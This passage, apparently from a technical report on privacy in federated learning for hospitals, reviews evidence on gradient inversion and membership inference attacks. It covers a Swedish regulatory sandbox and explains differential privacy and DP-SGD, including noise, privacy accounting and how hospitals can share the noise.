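Sceptics accept that attackers can rebuild records in the published experiments, but object that researchers made this easy by using small images, simple networks, a single training step per update, or software settings that hospitals don't use for training. They argue that if a hospital trains a modern image model in the ordinary way, nobody can rebuild a scan from the update it sends.

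Three papers re-examined gradient inversion attacks in 2025. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, by Du, Hu and colleagues, compared the attacks by how well they work in practice. *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, classified them by what they assume about the attacker. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, tested the main families experimentally. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), all three found the attacks much more limited in realistic settings than the early demonstrations implied. Valadi's team reached the same conclusion and tried to explain why the attacks fail. Five of the team's seven members work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated-learning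 software, so they have an interest in the result. The team has published its attack code.

### Giving the attacker good conditions

The attacker in these tests is an honest-but-curious server that sees each hospital's update separately. To make a failed attack informative, Valadi and colleagues gave the server better conditions than it would have in a real federation. Nearly every test used a batch of one image and one local step, and the server had the correct label. The researchers switched off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables neurons, and looked for images that seemed especially easy to rebuild. They repeated the attacks and tuned the settings extensively. If gradient matching fails under these conditions, it should also fail with larger batches and more steps.

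The attack compares the directions of the two gradients and penalises unsmooth images, as Geiping's did in 2020. Valadi and colleagues find it significant that the core method has hardly changed in seven years. They attribute most of the later improvement to researchers relaxing the assumptions or giving the attacker extra information, and very little to better ways of extracting data from a gradient.

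### Batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts the mean of the previous layer's outputs across the whole batch, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Normalisation turns both 2, 4, 6 and 20, 40, 60 into −1.22, 0, 1.22, so quite different inputs can give the rest of the network the same values. Changing one pixel also changes the mean and standard deviation, and therefore every other normalised value, which makes the attacker's search harder.

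During training, a batch normalisation layer also keeps running averages of the means and variances it has computed. The finished model uses these averages in inference mode, because a doctor may submit one patient at a time and the prediction shouldn't depend on who else is in the batch. Normalisation then becomes a fixed shift and scaling, which is much easier to reverse. Hospitals normally train in training mode, which uses the current batch's statistics instead.

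Many early attacks worked only on gradients computed in inference mode, with batch-normalisation statistics held fixed. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues at NVIDIA criticised this limitation in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), noting that even an earlier attack on medical images, by Kaissis and colleagues, had assumed fixed statistics. They found existing attacks impractical when hospitals updated the statistics during training.

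Hatamizadeh and colleagues then built a working attack that uses the running averages hospitals usually send with their updates. The server loads these averages into its own copy of the model and penalises any guessed image whose statistics don't match them. The search starts from typical images of the same kind, such as chest X-rays, instead of random pixels. In hospitals that the researchers class as high-risk, the attack recovered images even from updates that covered a full pass over the local data.

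Valadi and colleagues improved on this attack with a short calculation. With the usual software settings, a layer's running mean after one step is

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,\mu_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu_{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu_{\text{old}}.$$

The server knows $\mu_{\text{old}}$ because it sent that number at the start of the round. If it sent 0.50 and the hospital returned 0.53, the mean of the hospital's batch was 0.80. Earlier attacks used 0.53 as their target, although most of that figure comes from the server's own 0.50.

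The researchers tested the improved attack on two versions of ResNet18, a convolutional network, using batches of 16 small photographs. The versions have the same depth, width and capacity, but each block in the pre-activation version normalises its input and applies ReLU before the convolution, while the post-activation version performs the convolution first. The attack recovered recognisable content from the pre-activation version and nothing meaningful from the other. When the clients computed their updates in inference mode, the server could also reconstruct images from the post-activation version, so training-mode normalisation had helped to stop the attack.

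The SSIM scores hardly show this difference. The improved attack scored 0.054 on the pre-activation network and 0.041 on the post-activation one. But a weaker variant, which estimates the batch statistics from other images, scored only 0.040 on the pre-activation network, and the researchers counted that as a success. They judged success partly by looking at the pictures, which is reasonable because SSIM tracks recognisability poorly, but people could disagree about borderline images.

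### Does the gradient lead back to the image?

An attack can fail because the gradient contains too little information about the image, or because the search got stuck on the way to it. A better search could overcome the second problem but not the first. Valadi and colleagues designed a test, which they call a feasibility probe, to help tell them apart. It uses the real image $x^*$, which the researchers have and an attacker wouldn't, and a random starting image $x_0$. The probe moves in a straight line from one to the other:

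$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x^*$$

At points along this line, the researchers measure how much the next step towards the real image reduces the mismatch between the two gradients, and compare it with ten random steps of the same length from the same point. The non-specificity rate is the share of cases in which at least one random step reduces the mismatch more than the step towards the real image does. A rate of 0 means that no random step ever did better. If the step towards the real image were no different from a random step, the rate would be about 0.91, because each of the eleven steps would be equally likely to reduce the mismatch most.

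The probe was applied to three object detectors, which are models that draw boxes around things in a picture. A hospital might use one to mark nodules on a lung scan, but these tests used everyday photographs.

| Detector | Rate in training mode | Rate in inference mode |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In training mode, all three rates are close to chance. The step towards the real image made the mismatch worse at between 36% and 52% of the points. Full attacks also failed, producing only noise or a faint overall colour, even though each batch contained a single image. I think this is the strongest evidence in the study, because the probe and attack results are consistent and the probe results give a reason for the failure.

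In inference mode, the attack recovered an image only from YOLOv8-nano, and that image was faint. The first attempt failed because the mismatch varied by only about one part in ten billion along the whole line, too little for the number format that training software normally uses. The attack worked at higher numerical precision, so the first attempt alone would have made the model look safe.

An attack can fail even when the rate is low. Two image classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, had rates of 0.09 and 0.01 on small photographs, but the attack couldn't rebuild the images. A high rate doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a real search doesn't have to follow a straight line. The probe also stops working on larger images. At 224 by 224 pixels, the size of the chest X-rays in the GradInvDiff experiments, it gave a rate of 0 for every model, including those the attack couldn't break.

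### Modern classifiers and larger images

For images of that size, the evidence therefore comes only from full attacks. Valadi and colleagues attacked five modern classifiers in their standard form, again with one image per batch. The attack on Swin-T produced a partial reconstruction, with coarse shapes and colours. The attacks on SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T recovered weak traces of colour, and those on MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 produced almost nothing but noise.

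SwinV2-T is the successor of Swin-T and is about the same size. It moved the normalisation step later, much as in the two versions of ResNet18. Other things changed too, so it is unclear whether the move explains the difference.

By contrast, the attack accurately rebuilt small photographs, of 32 by 32 pixels, from the same two networks, Swin-T and SwinV2-T. To make the networks work at that size, the researchers first had to reduce the early layers' downsampling, which otherwise discards most of the detail. Many published attacks use images this small, and the sceptics are right that such results are weak evidence about full-size scans.

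In another test, Valadi and colleagues started the search from the real image with noise added. With the two Swin models, the attack recovered the image however much noise they had added. With ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the result was only as good as the starting point. They conclude that many different images fit those three networks' gradients about equally well, and that a better search therefore wouldn't help.

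The ranking of the five classifiers is less certain than the general finding. The researchers tested only one target image per setting, and they chose the full-size image because it was easy to rebuild from Swin-T. A different image might have been easier to rebuild from another network.

### Larger batches and more local steps

When Valadi and colleagues increased the batch from one image to two, the reconstruction from Swin-T became almost entirely noise. The server receives only the average of the two gradients, so an error in one guessed image can offset an error in the other, and many wrong pairs match that average nearly as well as the right one. Each further image adds unknown pixels, while the number of gradient entries stays the same.

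However, this protection depends on the attack. Division on a fully connected first layer and DAGER's exact method for text don't search through possible images, and both have recovered batches of 128. Even gradient matching recovered recognisable content from the pre-activation ResNet18 with a batch of 16 images.

Local steps hinder the attacker in a different way. The server sees the model before the hospital's first step and after its last. To match the update, it has to guess the batches and also every version of the model in between, and an early mistake carries over into all the later steps. The calculation that recovers the batch mean breaks down too. After two steps, the running mean is

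$$0.81\,\mu_{\text{old}} + 0.09\,\mu_1 + 0.10\,\mu_2,$$

which gives the server one equation for two unknown batch means, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. In the tuberculosis example, hospital E takes 20 steps, so the server learns a blend of 20 batches. Hospital A takes 400, and its last 22 batches make up about 90% of the blend. Hatamizadeh and colleagues likewise report that more local iterations make the statistics harder to estimate and the gradients harder to match. Small hospitals take fewer steps and so get less of this protection.

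Local steps may protect text and tables less, since Shrikanth and colleagues' attack and TabLeak both worked on FedAvg updates. Even many steps may not be enough if the model has a fully connected first layer. With plain gradient steps, dividing the total change in a neuron's weights by the total change in its bias gives a weighted average of the records of all the patients for whom the neuron fired. If it fired for only one patient, the result is that patient's exact record, whether the hospital took one step or 400.

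Hospitals also send updates every round. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage accumulated over several rounds as one way attacks have expanded. Valadi and colleagues tested single updates and left patterns across rounds to future work.

### What the sceptics' tests leave out

Valadi and colleagues limit their conclusion in ways that each matter for hospitals. It applies only to image classification and detection, with an honest-but-curious server that has no learned model of what the images look like.

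They left out image generators because a server in a privacy-sensitive federation may have no suitable images to train one on. This is a weak reason in medicine, since Wang and colleagues trained the generator for GradInvDiff on public medical images. GradViT (2022), an attack on photographs, also used prior knowledge from a trained network. It rebuilt 224-by-224 images from vision transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/16. In that study, vision transformers were more vulnerable than convolutional networks.

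The test meant to show how much any prior knowledge could help started the attack from a noisy copy of the real image. This helped the attacker only at the start, whereas a generator guides the search at every step. If a thousand images fit a gradient but only a few look like a chest X-ray, the gradient and the generator together reveal far more than either does alone.

Some hospital models also resemble the ones that leaked. Valadi and colleagues say that small convolutional networks, low resolution and pre-activation designs are common in medical imaging, and that their conclusions shouldn't be read as covering such models. This is a large exception for anyone citing the study in support of a hospital project.

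The study excludes active servers, treating them as a separate threat that hospitals can detect. It cites *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti et al., 2026) for the claim that clients can spot a manipulated model, but detection protects patients only if someone at the hospital runs the check.

Valadi and colleagues did not study tables of patient data, and they leave open whether their findings carry over to data other than images. Clinical risk models are often small networks with a fully connected first layer, and a server can recover a record by dividing some of that layer's gradients by others. Batch normalisation in later layers wouldn't prevent this, because the division uses only the first layer's gradients.

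Membership inference can still succeed when reconstruction fails, as it did on the brain scans that gradient matching could barely rebuild. Valadi and colleagues agree that gradients may still contain private information that no one can turn into a picture.

### The Swedish heart-failure pilot

Valadi and colleagues motivate their work with a Swedish project that, by their account, ended because a regulator feared gradient inversion. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to train a shared model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In autumn 2022, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised them in a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator helps a project interpret the law before the project starts. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the work.

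The regulator's own account, IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), describes a different worry. It doesn't discuss a server that rebuilds records from gradients. It asks whether one hospital could use the finished shared model, together with its own patient data, to learn about the other hospital's patients. It considers two attacks:

- In membership inference, the hospital feeds its own patients and invented ones into the shared model and trains a second model to recognise which records the shared model was trained on. It then tests other records and removes its own patients from the matches. Everyone in the training data has heart failure, so a match reveals a diagnosis.
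- In model inversion, the hospital starts with a random record and changes its values until the shared model predicts readmission with near certainty. According to the report, such a record was probably in the training data.

The second argument is doubtful. A model that has learned that age and earlier admissions raise the risk will give a very high probability to an invented patient who is extreme on both, so a prediction close to 1 doesn't by itself show that such a patient exists. The first attack is better founded, and later experiments with membership inference have made it more credible.

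The project used no real patient data, so nobody tested either attack on the hospitals' patients. The hospitals estimated that an attacker would need expert knowledge, intent and a few weeks of work. IMY's *English Summary* calls the attacks "possible, albeit cumbersome". That was enough for IMY to conclude that the hospitals would be disclosing personal data to each other, which requires a legal basis. Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret, and IMY didn't examine whether any exception applied. It found that each hospital appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients, and it stressed that its conclusion about disclosure didn't apply to every form of federated learning.

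The sceptics' evidence doesn't answer the objection from the regulator, IMY. Valadi and colleagues show that a server would struggle to rebuild images from updates, but IMY was concerned that a partner could learn facts from a shared model trained on tabular data. IMY also asked whether it could rule out an attack, while the sceptics ask whether one is likely to work under normal conditions.

The hospitals didn't extend the project, which Valadi and colleagues attribute to the regulator's findings. AI Sweden reports that a project called LeakPro followed the sandbox. Valadi and colleagues published their attack code in LeakPro. Work on the clinical problem also continued. Halmstad University's *AI model identifies heart failure patients at risk* (2025) describes a readmission model that continues work from an earlier collaboration with Region Halland.

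Valadi and colleagues also write that the Swedish regulatory stance has since shifted in favour of such technology. IMY's tone, at least, has become more encouraging. Its *Integritet och ny teknik 2020–2024* (2025) calls for more research on privacy-enhancing techniques and clearer guidance, and says federated analysis has the advantage that nobody has to share data or collect them in one place. It adds that no technique gives complete protection. In April 2026 slides on a secure hardware project, IMY (2026) again called it good to use privacy-enhancing techniques.

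Valadi and colleagues cite a government inquiry rather than IMY as their source for the shift. Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen's *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026) calls for public bodies to use more privacy-enhancing technology, but repeats that a model may memorise the personal data it was trained on and says federated learning needs to be combined with other protections. The pilot tested no such combination, and the inquiry thinks doing so might have changed the outcome. It also proposes that the government commission work on differential privacy in health care. Swedish authorities have thus become keener on federated learning with added safeguards, but they have not withdrawn the finding that stopped the pilot.

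The inquiry also describes a Norwegian sandbox from 2022, in which banks explored training a shared model to combat money laundering. Norway's data protection authority judged the risk of reconstructing personal data from the models to be low, but hard to assess because the technology was new. The banks planned to check for leaks after each participant trained the model, which may partly explain the milder assessment.

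### Conditions that decide whether an update leaks

A hospital can check most of the conditions below before it joins a federation. None of them is enough to protect patients, as the exceptions in the last column show.

| Condition | Leak more likely | Leak less likely | Exception or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Stored averages (inference mode) | Statistics of the current batch (training mode) | Pre-activation ResNet18 leaked in training mode, and RetinaNet resisted in both modes (Valadi and colleagues) |
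| Batch size | One record or a few | Many records | Exact attacks on first layers and on text recovered batches of 128 |
| Local steps | One | Many | An attack on text worked across 20 FedAvg settings |
| First layer | Fully connected, with ReLU | Convolutional | An attacker may be able to work back from a later fully connected layer |
| Image size | Small, with a network adapted to it | Full-size, with a standard modern network | Swin-T leaked coarse shapes from a single full-size image |
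| Attacker's knowledge of similar data | An image generator trained on similar scans | None | Public medical images are available for training a generator |
| Server | Alters the model | Follows the protocol | Hospitals can notice changes only if they check the model |
| Attacker's aim | Finding out whether a known person took part | Rebuilding a whole record | Average membership scores can hide a few patients who are almost fully exposed |

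## The case for adding noise with a formal guarantee

Supporters of noise accept much of the sceptics' evidence but don't want patients' privacy to depend on it. Training-mode batch normalisation, tabular data and long batches of text each seemed to protect patients until someone designed a better attack. A hospital also can't take back an update it has shared, so anyone who stores it today can try every attack published in the next twenty years.

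In 1997 Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in a medical database that contained no names, by matching gender, postcode and date of birth with the public voter register. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a NIST draft that became final in 2025, recounts the case and adds that for decades people had thought such harm impossible if names were properly removed. Pruning or masking gradients is a similarly informal defence. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025), a review of 74 studies, mentions some evidence that it limits leaks, and other studies in which more sophisticated attackers got around it.

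Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what any attack can learn about one person, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### What the definition promises

Suppose a hospital could train twice, once with a certain patient's record and once without it, keeping all other records the same. Because the training includes random noise, each run could produce many different updates. Differential privacy requires that any given result be about equally likely in both runs. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

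$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The two numbers $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) and $\delta$ (delta) make up the privacy budget. If delta is negligible, an epsilon of 0.1 allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of 1.1, an epsilon of 1 by a factor of 2.7, and an epsilon of 8 by a factor of almost 3,000.

For membership inference, let $S$ contain every update that would lead the attacker to conclude the patient was in the training data. If the attacker wrongly concludes this for 1% of people who were not in the data, an epsilon of 1 means the attacker can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of those who were. An epsilon of 8 puts practically no limit on the same attacker, although real attacks may succeed far less often than the limit allows. Near and Darais report a consensus that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many working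 systems use values up to 20, which provide protection only in some cases.

Delta allows for rare failures. A procedure that picks one of $n$ patients at random and publishes that patient's whole record satisfies the definition if delta is above $1/n$. Hospital A in the tuberculosis example has 10,000 patients, so its delta should be well below 0.0001, and 0.00001 is a common choice. The noise that hospitals use in training doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way and satisfies the definition for many pairs of epsilon and delta at once. In an example from Near and Darais, the same amount of noise corresponds to an epsilon of 1.45 if delta is 0.01 and 4.39 if delta is $10^{-20}$, so an epsilon is hard to interpret without its delta.

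The guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker already knows. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) allows for an attacker who knows the training procedure, has the model's parameters and even controls all the other records. Processing the output afterwards can't weaken the guarantee either. It still holds if an attacker feeds a protected update into a diffusion model trained on a million public X-rays, and it extends to the shared model that the server computes from protected updates.

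Differential privacy doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about a patient from general facts. If the readmission model shows that patients with several admissions often return, an insurer can apply this to any such patient, whether or not that person was in the training data. Preventing such inferences would stop the model from learning anything useful.

### Sensitivity and Gaussian noise

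The amount of noise a result needs depends on how much one record can change it. Suppose hospital E wants to publish its number of tuberculosis patients, which is 10. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. This maximum is the sensitivity. For a result $f$ that consists of many numbers, such as a gradient, the sensitivity is the greatest possible length of the difference:

$$\Delta = \max_{D, D'} \lVert f(D) - f(D') \rVert$$

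The Gaussian mechanism adds a random number to each entry of the result, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With a sensitivity of 1, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001, the standard deviation of the noise is about 4.8. Hospital E's count of 10 would usually come out between 5 and 15, which is nearly useless. Hospital A has 1,000 tuberculosis patients, and the same noise would change its count by about half a percent. Hiding one patient takes the same amount of noise at either hospital, so a hospital with more patients loses less accuracy.

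This formula appears in many papers, but it doesn't hold for large values of epsilon. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, note that the standard proof covers only values below 1, and they derive an exact condition for all values. At an epsilon of 1, the exact condition requires a standard deviation of only about 3.7, so the simple formula adds more noise than necessary and loses some accuracy. At an epsilon of 10, the simple formula gives 0.48, which is too little, because under the exact condition noise of that size has a delta of about 0.000023, more than twice the promised 0.00001. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) lists a dozen papers that used the simple formula where it fails. Mohammadi and colleagues' medical review also gives the formula without restricting it to epsilon below 1.

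### Training with clipped, noisy gradients

A gradient has no natural limit on its sensitivity, because one very unusual patient can produce an extremely long gradient. Abadi and colleagues' method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), imposes a limit. In each training step, the hospital does the following:

1. It puts each record into the batch independently, with a fixed probability $q$.
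2. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient is longer than a bound $C$, the hospital scales it down to length $C$. Otherwise it leaves the gradient alone.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum. From here on, $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier, the size of the noise relative to the clipping bound.
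5. It divides the noisy sum by the batch size $B$ and changes the parameters as in ordinary training.

If $\bar g_i$ is the clipped gradient of record $i$, the hospital uses

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

The method adds noise to the sum of the gradients before dividing by the batch size. Mohammadi and colleagues' review reverses these steps, adding noise of the same size after the division. With a batch of 1,000, that version would add 1,000 times as much noise as the method needs. Each patient's gradient also has to be clipped before the summing. Many programmers clip the average gradient to keep ordinary training stable, but this doesn't limit how much any single patient contributes.

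In the readmission model, the 70-year-old with three earlier admissions had the gradient $(-1, -1.5, -0.5)$, with length 1.87. With a clipping bound of 1, the hospital scales it down to $(-0.53, -0.80, -0.27)$. Clipping alone doesn't protect this patient, because it shrinks all three entries equally. Dividing the first two by the third still gives 2 and 3, which reveal the patient's exact age and number of admissions. If the noise multiplier is 1 and the three random numbers are 0.6, −1.1 and 0.9, the hospital sends $(0.07, -1.90, 0.63)$, and the same division gives an age of 51 and −3 admissions.

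DP-SGD also works against an active server. The server may choose parameters that isolate one patient at one neuron or make that patient's gradient enormous, but the hospital still clips the gradient and adds the same noise. Abadi and colleagues' analysis allows each step to depend on the outputs of all earlier steps, so a server that adjusts its attack from round to round still can't learn more than the stated privacy budget allows. The guarantee holds only if the hospital runs clipping and noise code that it trusts. Near and Darais strongly advise using well-tested software libraries, because it is easy to make mistakes in a home-made version.

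The guarantee covers only the numbers that have noise added to them. Hospitals on the FLIP platform also share counts of matching patients and performance figures for each round, and these would need noise and their own privacy budget. The running averages in a batch normalisation layer would too, but such layers are incompatible with DP-SGD anyway, because they make each patient's gradient depend on the other patients in the batch.

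Papers also use different definitions of when two datasets differ in one record. Abadi and colleagues count adding or removing a record, while others count replacing one record with another. Removing a record changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most $C$, but replacing one can change it by $2C$. The same epsilon can therefore require twice as much noise in one paper as in another.

### Adding up the budget over many steps

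A model needs hundreds or thousands of training steps, and each noisy gradient reveals a little more about the patients in the data. The simplest way to track the total is to add up the epsilons, so that ten results with an epsilon of 0.1 each add up to 1. Over thousands of steps, this sum becomes too large to give a useful guarantee, but it overstates the leak. In some steps the random noise makes it look as if a given patient was in the data, and in others as if the patient wasn't, and these errors partly cancel. The true total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

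Random sampling reduces the privacy loss further. If each step uses 1% of the records, each patient is absent from about 99 steps in 100, and an attacker can't tell which ones. A step that would have an epsilon of 1 for patients in the batch has an epsilon of only about 0.02 for a patient who had a 1% chance of being in it.

Abadi and colleagues combined the two effects in a calculation called the moments accountant. For $T$ steps, up to a constant and within a certain range, it gives

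$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{q \sqrt{T \ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

Taking four times as many training steps doubles epsilon. In one example, each batch contains 1% of the records, the noise multiplier is 4, delta is 0.00001, and training takes 10,000 steps, or 100 passes over the data. The best earlier accounting method gives an epsilon of 9.34, and the moments accountant gives 1.26. Both figures describe the same training with the same noise, but the moments accountant gives a tighter bound on the privacy loss. Later accountants compute epsilon numerically to any precision, and *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (Heikkilä, Koskela and colleagues, 2020) uses one of these.

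Sampling protects patients less at small hospitals. With batches of about 50, a patient has a 0.5% chance of being in a given batch at hospital A and a 10% chance at hospital E. If both hospitals use the same noise multiplier and make the same number of passes over their data, hospital E's epsilon is roughly 4.5 times as large as hospital A's.

The benefit also depends on how the hospitals sample. The analysis assumes that they pick each record independently, but programmers often shuffle the records and cut the list into batches because that is faster. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Heikkilä and colleagues found another weakness when several hospitals draw one joint batch of fixed size. Suppose five hospitals together draw exactly 200 of their 20,000 records. If hospital A is dishonest and knows that none of its own 10,000 records were drawn, it can infer that all 200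 came from the others, so each of their patients had a 2% chance of being in the batch instead of 1%. Independent sampling avoids this problem, and each hospital can do it without coordinating with the rest.

Researchers often leave tuning out of the privacy budget, although every trial of a learning rate or clipping bound uses the patients' records again. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged this omission when they compared training methods in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. A hospital that tries twenty settings and reports the epsilon of the best run has revealed more about its patients than that epsilon implies.

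### Where the accuracy goes

DP-SGD makes a model less accurate in two ways. The first is clipping, which distorts the gradient before any noise is added. In the readmission example, the second patient's gradient $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$ has a length of 0.71, so the hospital leaves it unchanged. Clipping changes the sum of the two gradients from $(-0.5, -1.5, 0)$ to $(-0.03, -0.80, 0.23)$. The first patient's evidence that age matters has almost disappeared from the sum, because clipping shrank that patient's gradient but not the second's. This error is systematic, so it doesn't average out over many steps. A higher clipping bound reduces the error but increases the noise in proportion.

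The second is the noise itself. Every parameter receives its own random number, and the combined length of all these numbers grows with the square root of the number of parameters, $d$. After division by the batch size, the noise has a length of about

$$\frac{\sigma C \sqrt{d}}{B}.$$

The useful signal is the average of the clipped gradients, and its length is at most $C$. It reaches $C$ only if every patient's gradient is at least that long and they all point in the same direction. The table gives the length of the noise for a noise multiplier and clipping bound of 1, so the signal's length is at most 1.

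| Parameters | Batch of 32 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 31 | 1.0 |
| 100 million | 313 | 10 |

Training can still work when the noise is longer than the signal. The noise points in a new random direction at every step, while the signal keeps pointing roughly the same way. Over 100 steps, a steady signal adds up to 100 times its length and the noise to only 10 times. It would seem that a hospital could train for longer and let the noise average out, but more steps also use up more of the budget. To keep the same epsilon, the hospital has to raise the noise multiplier. Liu and colleagues work this out for a hospital that uses all its $n$ records at every step. The accumulated noise then grows in proportion to $T$, just as the signal does, so longer training doesn't improve the ratio. The length of the noise relative to the signal is roughly proportional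 to

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{n\,\varepsilon}.$$

A hospital can therefore reduce the loss of accuracy by using more patients, a weaker guarantee or a smaller model. Larger batches help too, but less than the table suggests, because each patient is then more likely to be in any given batch. With the number of passes fixed, a batch four times as large requires about twice the noise multiplier, so the noise halves instead of falling to a quarter.

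Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, proved how small the loss of accuracy can be when each hospital protects its own updates. Even without noise, a model has some error because it learns from a limited number of patients. Privacy adds little to this error as long as the number of parameters is below about $n\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of records per hospital. With 4,000 patients per hospital and an epsilon of 1, the limit is about 4,000 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is more than enough for a risk score based on fifty laboratory values, but far too few for an image network with millions of parameters.

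The proof assumes that the hospitals' patients are alike and that the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. The readmission model's loss is convex, but those of neural networks are not. *Private Non-Convex Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (Lowy, Ghafelebashi and Razaviyayn, 2022) presents algorithms for non-convex losses. Near and Darais similarly advise that current methods work best for simple models and very large datasets.

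Hospitals can train part of a large model on public data without adding noise. Heikkilä and colleagues trained the convolutional layers of an image network on public photographs, kept them fixed, and trained only the remaining layers on private data. This lowers $d$, but a hospital needs public images similar enough to its own.

### Who adds the noise

Each hospital can add enough noise to protect its own patients before sending its update. Alternatively, hospitals can send exact updates to a trusted server that adds noise once. They can also each add a share of the noise and use secure aggregation, so that the server sees only the noisy sum.

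Lowy and Razaviyayn argue for the first arrangement because patients trust their own hospital with their records but may not trust the server or the other hospitals. The guarantee therefore has to cover everything a hospital sends, whatever the others do. Some papers call this local differential privacy, but Lowy and Razaviyayn reserve that name for a stricter rule under which patients add noise to their own data before even their doctor sees it. Each hospital can also set its own privacy budget, which Liu and colleagues consider useful when hospitals in different states or countries have different legal duties.

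With a trusted server, the model needs less noise, but the server receives exact updates and could run any of the attacks on them. The noise then protects patients only from the partner hospitals and from people who receive the finished model.

Hospitals can share the noise because the sum of independent normal noises is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances. If the total needs a variance of $\sigma^2$, each of $N$ hospitals can add noise with a variance of $\sigma^2/N$. Heikkilä and colleagues tested this on small photographs. The accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a trusted server, and clearly better than when every participant added enough noise to protect itself, especially at an epsilon below 2. The comparison between the arrangements is more informative than the absolute figures, because the network reached only about 75% accuracy even without noise, far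 below the best models of the time.

When five equal hospitals protect themselves separately, each adds the full variance required, so the sum has five times the required variance. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as large as with shared noise. This factor would be 10 for 100 participants and 1,000 for a million phones, so separate noise is far more practical for a handful of hospitals than for phones.

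Sharing saves less if some hospitals might be dishonest. A hospital knows its own noise and can subtract it from the result, and hospitals that collude can subtract all of theirs. To allow for $T$ colluders, Heikkilä and colleagues require each hospital to add a variance of at least

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N - T - 1}.$$

| Arrangement for five equal hospitals | Parties a patient has to trust, besides their own hospital | Noise in the average, relative to a trusted server |
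|---|---|---|
| A trusted server adds the noise | The server | 1.0 |
| Hospitals share the noise, allowing for one colluder | All but one of the other hospitals, and the aggregation protocol | 1.3 |
| Hospitals share the noise, allowing for three colluders | At least one other hospital, and the aggregation protocol | 2.2 |
| Each hospital adds all the noise it needs | Nobody | 2.2 |

In a federation of five, allowing for three colluding members reduces accuracy as much as having each member add noise separately. A small federation therefore benefits from sharing the noise only if its members mostly trust one another.

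Hospitals also have a reason to train together when each adds its own noise. Averaging five updates cancels part of the noise, leaving about 2.2 times less than in any one hospital's update. A hospital that trains alone with DP-SGD uses the same privacy budget without getting this reduction. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, on sensor data from passing vehicles, participants did better training alone when nobody added noise, but training together was better when everybody did. This comparison assumes that a hospital training alone would need noise too. If it keeps its model to itself and trusts its own staff, it may not need any, and joining a federation would mean accepting noise it could have avoided.

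### Protecting a record, a patient or a hospital

An epsilon has a clear meaning only once someone defines what counts as one record. Near and Darais call this choice the unit of privacy and write that it is in many ways more important than epsilon.

Standard DP-SGD protects one record. If every patient has a single X-ray in the data, it also protects the patient. But in the readmission model, a record may be one admission, and a patient with heart failure may have six. A record-level epsilon of 0.5 limits what an attacker can learn about any one admission. For all six together, epsilon rises to about 3, and delta also increases. Adding or removing all of the patient's records can then change the probability of a given result by a factor of 20, compared with 1.6 for a single admission. An attacker may be unable to tell whether the patient came in on a certain day but still be able to tell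 that the patient has heart failure. The sickest patients tend to have the most records, so they get the weakest protection.

A hospital can protect each patient's full set of records by keeping at most $k$ of them and increasing the noise by a factor of $k$. With $k = 2$, the noise doubles and the hospital discards part of the histories of frequently admitted patients, whose records are the most useful for training a readmission model. It could instead combine all of a patient's admissions into one gradient and clip that. This keeps every record without increasing the noise, but each batch then has one gradient per patient instead of one per admission, so the noise is averaged over fewer gradients.

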